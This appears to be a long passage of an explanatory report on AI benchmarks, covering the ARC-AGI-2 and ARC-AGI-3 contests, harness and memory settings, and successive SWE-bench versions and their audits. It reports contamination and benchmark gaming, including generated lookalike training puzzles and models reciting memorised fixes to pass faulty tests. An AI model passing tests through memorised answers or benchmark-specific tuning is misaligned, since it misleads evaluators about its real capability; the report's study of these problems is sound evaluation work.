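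This is why the foundation says humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2. It means that some testers solved each puzzle, not that a typical person could solve them all. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle on average, so a puzzle could pass even if seven or eight of them failed. A system that scores 75% may therefore be well ahead of the average tester.

All the hidden puzzles in the 2025 contest came from the new set. Each team's program had 12 hours on four graphics processors, with no internet access, to answer 240 of them, or about three minutes per puzzle. NVARC, a team of the NVIDIA researchers Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, placed first among 1,455 teams. It scored 24.03% on the private set at a computing cost of about 20 cents a puzzle. The ARChitects came second with 16.53%.

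NVARC followed the ARChitects' 2024 design but put more effort into the training data. The team mass-produced synthetic puzzles and trained a small model, with at most 4 billion parameters, on 3.26 million samples, including altered copies. The model then trained again on each hidden puzzle.

The new puzzles were much harder, which could account for the whole fall in the winning scores from 53.5% to 24%, so the fall doesn't show how much of the old score came from preparation. CompressARC, a 2025 entry, starts from random numbers and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, so it cannot have practised on similar ones. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2, a steeper proportional fall than that of the contest winners. The comparison is rough, because 4% of 120 puzzles is only about five and CompressARC's designers knew what ARC puzzles look like.

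Commercial models, which didn't have to fit on four graphics processors, improved much faster. Late in 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at 81 cents a puzzle. The startup Poetiq built a harness that made the same model revise its answers repeatedly, and the foundation verified a score of 54% at $31 a puzzle. By Christmas, Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at less than $8 a puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). In July 2026, *PoTRE* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 94 of 120 puzzles with a different harness.

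So the harder set lasted for less than a year against commercial systems, even though every puzzle in it was new.

### Manufacturing practice puzzles

The foundation has an explanation for part of this speed. It describes a loop that a developer could run without ever seeing a hidden puzzle:

1. Ask a model to invent more puzzles of the ARC kind.
2. Have a model solve them, writing out its reasoning.
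3. Check the answers automatically and discard the wrong ones.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to right answers, then start again with the improved model.

Suppose the model writes a short program for a new rule, "cut out the smallest shape". The program can turn any number of random grids into correct outputs. A second copy of the model gets only the grids and has to find the rule. When its output matches the program's, the developer keeps the copy's reasoning as a training example. No person has to check the outputs, because an ARC answer is either exactly right or wrong.

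The foundation thinks this could scale to millions of puzzles, covering the range of ARC rules so densely that a model would hardly need to adapt to a new one. This is domain-specific overfitting, and it gets around ARC's main precaution, which was to write each puzzle by hand with a rule that no other puzzle shared. The public and hidden puzzles were still similar in kind, so among millions of computer-generated rules there may well be one close to a given hidden rule.

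Models can do some of the steps. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes using Gemini 3.1 Pro to write programs that solve the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. People had already written 400 such programs for the training puzzles. Shown five of these at a time as examples, Gemini wrote correct programs for 361 of 392 evaluation puzzles.

Nguyen and Trinh's results cast some doubt on whether the loop raises scores by much. They generated 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 distinct rules, which took about 56 hours to build on ordinary processors. When they trained NVARC's published model further on 1,920 records of real puzzles, its average score on the semi-private set rose from 28.96% to 31.72%. When they trained it on the generated puzzles as well, it scored 28.61%, no better than before the extra training.

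The generated puzzles may have been too different from ARC's. Their grids were larger, and the output had the same shape as the input in only 10% of pairs, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set. The model had also already been trained on millions of synthetic samples, so it may have had little to gain from more. The experiment does show that quantity isn't enough, and that generated puzzles also have to resemble the benchmark's.

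Nguyen and Trinh also tried one small round of the loop, using known puzzles instead of invented ones. They ran a reasoning model, Qwen3.8-27B, on the puzzles, kept 1,036 pieces of reasoning that ended in the right answer, and trained the model on them. Its score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%, but most of the gain came from changes in how they ran the model during the test. This does not refute the foundation's explanation, because the foundation has in mind millions of examples, not one round with a thousand. But it does mean that the explanation needs evidence from the commercial models.

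### Gemini 3 and the colour code

The foundation's evidence comes from its own test of Gemini 3. The foundation sends puzzles to models as arrays of digits, and its instructions mention neither ARC nor colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning on one puzzle included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC assigns those colours to 3 and 6.

Nothing about the digit 6 suggests magenta, so the model is very unlikely to have guessed the match. It must have learned ARC's colour code in training, and it recognised the puzzles as ARC's from their format alone. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data are "well-represented" in the model.

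That conclusion seems right but limited. ARC's puzzles had been public since 2019, and people had written so much code and commentary about them that a model could learn the colour code from ordinary web text. The quotation doesn't show that Gemini had seen any hidden puzzle, or that Google had generated lookalikes. Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional, and they cannot say how much it helped.

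Knowing the colour code is a sign that a model is familiar with ARC, though it barely helps with solving the puzzles, since a solver can find "cut out the larger shape" without knowing what colour 6 is. A direct test would compare the model's scores on ARC puzzles with its scores on equally hard puzzles in a format it had never practised. A model that had merely practised ARC would do much worse on the unfamiliar format. New ARC puzzles, like the new arithmetic problems in GSM1k, would not reveal this, because the practice would help with those too.

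The foundation similarly concluded that benchmark designers need hidden problems that differ in kind from anything in the public set.

### The 2026 contest

By then ARC Prize had already planned one more year of ARC-AGI-2. The rules in its *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* kept the target at 85% on the private set within Kaggle's computing limits, which nobody had reached in the two earlier contests. They also made this the last official Kaggle contest to use the puzzles.

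*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the foundation announced the results on 4 December 2026. Four teams passed 85%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same figure and adds that it came from the hidden part of the test.

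In general terms, Faisal attributes the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes in more detail how one strong entry worked. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private puzzles.

Frieder's system runs several copies of an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, independently. Each copy writes a program meant to turn the example inputs into the example outputs, runs it and corrects it. Another agent then inspects the solutions and revises the proposed answers. This resembles the search of 2020, except that the model writes the operations that developers once wrote by hand. Much of the remaining work was fitting a large model onto four small processors, and Frieder credits the result to many such choices, none of them decisive on its own.

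Nguyen and Trinh entered the same open model on the same hardware, also gave it a tool for checking programs, and reached 56.67%. The two entries were about 30 points apart, and the difference must come from what the developers did with the model.

The contest's tight limits complicate what otherwise looks like a clear case of developer-specific engineering. The foundation had measured Nguyen and Trinh's other reasoning model, Qwen3.8-27B, at 42.4% with no time limit. Under contest conditions it scored 26.81% at first and 44.03% after all their work, which is close to its untimed score. Most of that 17-point gain seems to be ability that the limits had suppressed and the engineering recovered.

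Chen's 91.25% could contain both kinds of gain. The private puzzles were hidden and the programs ran offline, so we can rule out memorised answers but not long practice on similar puzzles. The winners had to publish their code, so other researchers can now run it on puzzles of a different kind and compare the scores.

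## ARC-AGI-3: interactive games built to resist preparation

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026 in an attempt to create hidden problems that differ in kind from the public ones. It replaced the grid puzzles with small video games. Researchers had tested programs on unseen games before, but these games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and what counts as winning.

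On each turn, the player sees a picture of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, then presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. In the public game cd82, for instance, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to copy a pattern in the top left corner by turning the container the right way before dipping it.

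The grid puzzles gave a solver all the evidence at once, but in these games the player has to collect it by acting, choose a goal and plan how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and the later ones combine what the player has learned so far.

### Making 135 games

The foundation set up its own game studio. *ARC-AGI-3*, its technical paper, credits a main team of eight game developers, a lead designer and two engineers. Each developer worked on three or four games at once, and thinking of a new game was often harder than programming it. ARC Prize also said it would spend donations from AI labs on more and better games, and its policy gives donors no access to the hidden ones.

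The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and they avoid color conventions such as green for "go". Each has a four-character name such as cd82, because a descriptive name might reveal the goal. The studio also had programs play each game at random for up to a million moves, to check that no level after the first could be won by luck alone.

This guarded against a method that had worked in a 2025 preview contest. The winner, from the AI lab Tufa Labs, trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, then used it to search for a winning combination. This method scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

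Every game also had to differ from existing video games and from the studio's other games. In practice, the foundation checks this by comparing the lengths of programs that play the games. Two games are probably too alike if a single program that plays both is at least 50% shorter than their two separate programs joined together. If each separate program has 400 lines, for example, the single program would have 400 lines or fewer.

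The check is more lenient than it sounds. A program that plays both games can't be shorter than the shortest program for either one. If A needs 200 lines and B needs 600, the limit is 400, and no program that plays B can meet it. Strictly applied, the check rejects two games only if the shortest program for one also plays the other, which is close to the criterion Chollet proposed for games in 2019. It catches games that differ only in appearance, but two games could share nine tenths of their logic and still pass. Nobody knows the shortest program for a game, so the result also depends on how compactly people write the programs they compare.

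The finished games form three sets:

- 25 public games, which show people the format
- 55 semi-private games, for testing commercial models
- 55 private games, for the open contest

ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, and developers could train on the public ones. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, which are too few to train on, and 110 private ones. The foundation deliberately left many of the private games' mechanics out of the public games, so a developer who studies the public set should learn little about the private one.

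Human testing was a large part of the work. The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. Testers received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. If each tester came once, the attendance fees alone came to about $56,000 to $68,000.

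### Scoring by the number of actions

To score well, a player has to win without wasting moves. Thinking and running code don't count as actions, but every move in the game does. For each level that a machine completes:

level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 1%. If it takes 20, it scores 25%. Without the squaring, these scores would be 10% and 50%, and the foundation wanted to penalise trial and error more heavily than that. (On the official leaderboard, the machine that needed 100 actions would actually get nothing. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human baseline, so the lowest score for a completed level is 4%.)

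Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a five-level game, like those in the foundation's examples, a machine might match the human baseline on levels 1 and 2, take twice as many actions as the baseline on level 3, which earns 25% for that level, and then get stuck. Its score for the game would be (1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 25%) ÷ 15, or 25%. A machine that never finishes level 5 can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays the first four.

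Published descriptions of the rule differ because the foundation revised it three weeks after launch. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, the 14 April revision changed the human baseline and the cap on a level's score.

The baseline for each level used to be the number of actions the second-best tester took. It is now the upper median among the testers who finished the level, which is the third-best result out of four or five. If four testers finished in 40, 50, 80 and 120 actions, the old baseline would be 50 and the new one 80. A machine that took 100 actions would score 25% under the old rule and 64% under the new one.

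The cap on each level's score rose from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a single weak level had been enough to pull a strong player's total below 100%. If a machine comfortably beats the human baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game and scores 70% on the last, its total is 90% under the old cap and exactly 100% under the new one, which is still the maximum for a whole game. The formula in the April paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132% on one level, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's current documentation both give 115%.

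ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that "Humans score 100%". In *momom2's shortform*, the forum user momom2 called the contrast with AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measure to get the result it wanted. momom2 objected that the scoring rule sets the human baseline at 100% by definition and penalizes anything slower.

The criticism of the slogan is fair. As with ARC-AGI-2, it means only that at least two testers solved each game, and OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. But the squaring can't explain the gap between humans and models, because the best models of March 2026 scored about half a percent under the same rule, roughly a hundredth of the average tester's estimated score.

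### Keeping prepared systems off the leaderboard

The foundation wanted its official leaderboard to show how a system copes with games it wasn't prepared for, like a tester on a first visit to the centre. So it decided to discount gains from targeting ARC-AGI-3 as far as it could. It would test models only through general-purpose interfaces, without tools or a special harness, and give each the same five-sentence prompt. It would never report scores on the public games. Anyone with a custom harness could post results on a separate community leaderboard, which the foundation does not normally verify.

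To support this policy, the foundation cites an experiment in which it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). It then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, let a model write Python code to search the record of its past moves. On a variant of a game called TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with this harness and 0% without it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it.

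The foundation concluded that a harness's success on games its builders have seen does not carry over to unseen games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* likewise describes the first result as coming from a known game. But TR87 is not one of the three games the researchers worked from. If they had not seen it, the 97.1% shows that the harness carried over to one new game, though not to the other. That is a good reason to distrust an average over a few games, but it is only weak evidence that harnesses are useless elsewhere. The experiment better supports the foundation's other conclusion, that models could read the grids well enough to play.

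Banning harnesses also doesn't stop a company from preparing its own model. A developer could train a model on thousands of lookalike games, as may have happened with the ARC puzzles, and then sell it as a general-purpose model. The one indirect safeguard in ARC Prize's testing policy is that a commercial interface must earn over $10 million a month to qualify. The theory is that a company with so many customers can't risk specialising in a benchmark.

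### From under 1% to 30%

At launch, Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. Two newer models did no better that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and describes what the foundation found in 160 recordings of their play.

The models often noticed what an action did but couldn't turn it into a rule. In cd82, Opus 4.7 saw within six steps that one key turned the container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 played ls20 as if it were the arcade game Breakout. Winning a level didn't always mean that a model had understood it. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the assumption that a click teleported its character. It then got stuck on the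 second level, which required matching and pushing shapes.

Scores then rose quickly. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Anthropic's Opus 5 reached 30.2% soon afterwards.

Harness builders got much higher scores from the same models. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in the foundation's own test on the same games. The higher score slightly overstates the harness's effect, because the team replayed any game that scored below 80 with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system had raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

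The foundation's documents disagree about which games are harder. The technical paper describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, whereas the current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's official scores, 13.33% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper better. Under the policy, the foundation uses the gap between the two sets to watch for leaks, but that gap is hard to interpret without knowing which set is harder to begin with.

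### What the standard harness threw away

According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol scored low because the official test deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again on every turn.

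The test also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 40 pictures at one character per cell. People needed around 50 actions for a single late level of one public game, and after that many actions a model's record would no longer include its first moves.

OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning from turn to turn and used "compaction", in which the system summarises a conversation that has grown too long, instead of deleting old material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI said it trains its models to work this way and uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent.

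Chollet accepted most of this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that are open to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He granted that comparisons between companies become less equal when each uses its own settings, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

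### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September, the foundation published two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model writes in its replies. The provider's adapter uses the company's own memory features, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort:

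| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
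| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The foundation reports single runs rather than averages, so small differences in the table mean little. In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, which may be partly chance. The best run cost about $340 a game, compared with roughly $13 for a human tester's attempt.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

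Astra's notes suggest that it managed this with the help of a compact shorthand it invented for each game. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" stood for two changes to coloured mechanisms, in order. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote one to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols' movements.

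### Is a model's memory part of the model?

Astra's two best scores are 37 points apart, and the foundation decided that they measure different things. The standard harness compares all companies' models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to win under those conditions too. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory its makers designed for it. The foundation now reports both scores, with a label for each, although at launch it had planned to use no harness for official results.

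Constantin (2026) was more critical in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with no reasoning effort, 34 points more than in the standard harness with maximum effort. Constantin also objected to a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness.

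The objection to the comparison is correct, but the headline is overstated. In OpenAI's July test, Sol ran with retained reasoning and compaction and still scored only 38.3%, though that was on the public games. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. Better memory helped both models a great deal, but it can't explain most of the difference between them.

The result for no reasoning effort is still odd. If the model does no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to retain, and the extra 61 points must have come from something else, perhaps the way the adapter handles long histories. The dispute would then be as much about which past moves a model can see as about its private reasoning.

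Chollet's distinction seems the right way to decide whether the adapter counts as preparation. OpenAI built these settings for its products, not for these games, so they should help with any long task. The human testers also kept their thoughts from one move to the next, while a model in the standard harness has to write down anything it will need later. Writing such notes is a useful skill, but the human testers didn't need it.

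Astra can't have memorised the solutions to hidden games unless they leaked, but neither harness's results show how much OpenAI had trained it on similar games. Such training is harder to target because the hidden games differ from the public ones, and the foundation interprets the result as a "step-function change" in what models can do. A natural check would be to give Astra equally hard games in a format that looks nothing like ARC-AGI-3.

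Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, raised a similar doubt in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called the system impressive and was pleased to see it build symbolic models of the games, because he has long argued that AI needs such models. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected plenty of problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also denied that success on ARC-AGI-3 proves general intelligence, and the foundation agrees.

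By December, the leading models had nearly the same adapter scores. Faisal reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In the standard harness, the same two models scored 70.3% and 49.8%, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 81.2%. Scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in less than nine months when models kept their own memory, but they still differ between models that have to rely on notes.

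### The open contest

The 2026 contest used the private games. Entries to this track could run for up to nine hours on a single graphics processor, without internet access, according to Frieder, whose team entered both ARC tracks. The foundation offered a grand prize of $700,000 for a score of 100%.

Nobody won it, but Tufa Labs came first with 72.56%, and Fields Model, the winner of the ARC-AGI-2 track, came second. These entrants had months to prepare for ARC-AGI-3, so their scores measure something different from those on the official leaderboard. But there was a limit to how much they could usefully prepare. When ARC Prize announced the leaders at the end of June, the third-placed entrant, Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, said that results on the public games were a poor guide to results on the hidden ones. The foundation had made the two sets different for this purpose.

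Tufa Labs was also leading in June, with a program called The Duck. It ran a small open model that played by writing and running Python code, much like the Duke harness. The team found that its hand-built tools made the model play worse. It credited its gains to better models and to showing the model the board as an image as well as text, so at least in this case, specialised engineering contributed little to the rising score.

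Frieder puts more weight on engineering. In that system, each agent tests guesses about a game a few moves at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. The system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, which is not directly comparable with Tufa Labs' final score. Nobody trained the model on the test games, but one of the final entries switched after six hours to a version with extra reinforcement learning (training by reward). As in the team's ARC-AGI-2 entry, much of the other work went into fitting the 176-billion-parameter model onto the contest's hardware.

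The contest's prize for the best paper also went to a method for keeping a searchable record. The method, by Alexis Fox, the first author of the work on the Duke harness, and co-authors, stores everything a model has seen and done and lets the model search that history with code. Retained reasoning and compaction serve much the same purpose, but they work inside the company's own system.

### ARC-AGI-4

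The testing policy now commits the foundation to a new version of the benchmark roughly every year, because each test through a company's interface exposes the semi-private games a little more. Besides replacing those games, the next version will test something new.

In its September report, the foundation pointed out that the games of ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses the improvement to make further ones. By December, according to Faisal, the foundation was aiming to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones.

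Tasks that require a new idea may be harder to score than the games. A program can check whether a player has finished a level, and ten testers are enough to show that people can finish it. To recognise a new idea, a grader has to know what ideas already exist, including those in the model's training data.

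## SWE-bench: successive replacements of a programming test

SWE-bench is a test built from the bugs that programmers report in each other's code and the fixes they publish. Programmers constantly produce more of both, so new problems don't have to be invented the way ARC's puzzles and games were. SWE-bench has had two main replacements since 2023, and the hard part each time was making sure that the problems were fair.

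### From bug report to test problem

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, users report faults in "issues". A programmer who fixes a fault submits the change as a "pull request", often with automated tests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it.

One issue in Django, a toolkit for building websites, was that a login function queried the database even when there was no username. The accepted fix added two lines that make the function stop at once if the username or password is missing. In the SWE-bench problem based on this issue, a model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests. Its version has to pass the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it. The tests that already passed before the fix must still pass, which shows whether the change broke something else.

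Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 problems, with an average of 438,000 lines of code to search and 33 lines to change. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% when a simple search program chose which files to show it, and 4.8% when it got exactly the files that the human fix had changed.

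The team said the process needed "almost no human intervention", and expected to keep adding problems and to test each model on issues newer than its training data. But using public code also makes contamination likely, because developers train models on code from GitHub, and any later copy of Django contains the fix to the login function. Jimenez and colleagues took it as a good sign that most models did about equally well on issues from before and after the start of 2023, but scores were under 5%, so there was little memorisation to detect.

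### SWE-bench Verified

By August 2024, the best agents (models that can run commands and edit files over many steps) scored 20% on the original set. Flaws in the benchmark caused some of their failures. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test checked for a warning in the exact words that the project's programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model was not shown, so a model that only made the setting work would fail.

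OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of the problems, with three people on each, and dropped a problem if any of the three found a serious flaw. They flagged unfair tests in 61.1% of the problems and vague descriptions in 38.3%. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the problems and kept 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified. The process took 5,097 reviews, or about ten for every problem kept.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the old one. The 500 problems were somewhat easier on average, but scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the review had removed impossible ones. The review did not address contamination, and OpenAI warned at launch that models trained on internet text had probably seen the problems.

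### OpenAI's first audit

Verified lasted 18 months. The leading score took six months to rise from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 (59.4%), all of which had passed the 2024 review.

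In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow. The tests for one problem imported a function called `get_annotation`, which was not named in the problem description, so any solution that used a different name failed. In another 26, the tests were too broad. One human fix resolved three separate issues in a mathematics library, and the tests covered all three, but the problem description covered only one.

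The audit also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from around Django 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem, for up to 15 turns. Each reproduced the accepted fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. Given a fragment of the login issue, GPT-5.2 exactly reproduced the two lines that the fix added. The fragment mentioned the username, so part of the fix was easy to guess, but it didn't mention the password.

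In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro.

### SWE-bench Pro

The data company Scale AI released Pro in September 2025. Deng, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) wanted problems that were harder and less contaminated than those in Verified. Only one or two lines needed changing in 161 of Verified's 500 problems, while the human-written fixes in Pro averaged 107 lines across four files.

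To limit contamination, the team took 731 public problems and 858 held-out ones from projects with "copyleft" licences. These licences generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share that software on the same terms, and the team expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. This protects the problems less than secrecy would, because the code is still on the web. The team took another 276 problems from 18 private projects whose code it bought from startups. The best model solved only 17.8% of those, though this may be partly because the startups' code was harder, not just unfamiliar.

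To make the tests fair, people rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements, including any function names the tests relied on. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

The leading score on the public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but not all of this was progress. The 23.3% matches GPT-5's score at medium effort in a run that capped spending at $2 per problem. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% in that run and 42.7% in the paper's main results, which list no such cap.

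### OpenAI's second audit

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automated filter marked 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious. AI agents investigated these inside the projects' code, and a researcher then made the final decision on each, judging 200 to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI put the share of broken problems at about 30%. Nobody reviewed the 445 problems that the filter let through, so the true share could be higher.

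Some tests were too strict, and others could let an incomplete fix pass. Some descriptions were misleading or left out things that the tests checked. Most of these are faults that Verified's reviewers had looked for and that Pro's written requirements were supposed to prevent.

OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it is not a neutral judge. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) reports that the 80.3% belonged to a rival's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But OpenAI had been just as critical of Verified, which it had helped build.

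SWE-bench Pro seems to have reduced contamination. When OpenAI questioned models about the benchmark in February, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model could recite a complete fix. Longer fixes are also harder to recite, so the licences may not fully explain the reduction.

| Set | Main defect it was meant to cure | Leading score at launch | Leading score when OpenAI dropped it | Time between |
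|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Earlier programming tests were short and self-contained | 1.96% | 20% | 10 months |
| Verified | Unfair tests and vague descriptions | 33.2% | 80.9% | 18 months |
| Pro | Contamination and easy problems | 23.3% | 80.3% | 10 months |

### What a noise ceiling does

Suppose 30 of 100 problems have tests that reject correct answers because they check for something the description leaves out. A perfect programmer would solve the other 70, so the noise ceiling is near 70%. Anyone who scores 80 must have passed at least 10 of the faulty problems, either by remembering the accepted fix or by guessing what the tests look for.

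Faulty problems can also misrank models that score below the ceiling. Suppose model A solves 63 of the 70 sound problems and none of the faulty ones, so it scores 63. Model B solves 56 of the sound problems but reproduces memorized fixes for 12 faulty ones, so it scores 68 and ranks above A.

For Pro, a ceiling of 70% is probably a little too low, because a perfect programmer would still pass thin tests, which check too little. OpenAI's engineers most often chose thin tests as the fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, and its agents did so in 4.1%. If those problems are not counted as faulty, the ceiling rises to between 75% and 77%, which is still below Fable 5's score of 80.3%. On either count, Fable 5 must have passed at least 26 problems with unfair tests or descriptions.

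Tests that check too little also inflate scores. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 that passed Verified's tests. It points out that the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

Verified's scores went much further past their ceiling. If its only faulty problems are the 82 that OpenAI found, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, or 485 of the 500 problems, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82. (Vals AI, which tests models with one simple harness, has since stopped running the benchmark because it is saturated.)

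Memory is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one. OpenAI chose problems that o3 did not solve consistently, so o3 may have solved some occasionally. A careful programmer asked to fix one bug in a function might also notice and fix the other two that the tests cover. We can infer from the ceiling that something other than fair problem-solving raised the score, but not whether it was memory or good guesses.

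### Collecting recent issues automatically

The team behind SWE-bench had expected to add new issues continually, but the set had not changed by May 2025, when teams at Microsoft and the cloud computing company Nebius released automated versions. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes the Nebius version, and *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's, which is called SWE-bench-Live.

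The slowest part of making these problems is getting an old version of a project to run with the right versions of the other software it needs. For a similar collection called SWE-Gym, this took people more than 200 hours. Both teams gave the job to language models, which read a project's installation instructions, try them and correct the errors. Microsoft's system also hides software released after the date of the code, so that the model can't install a newer, incompatible version.

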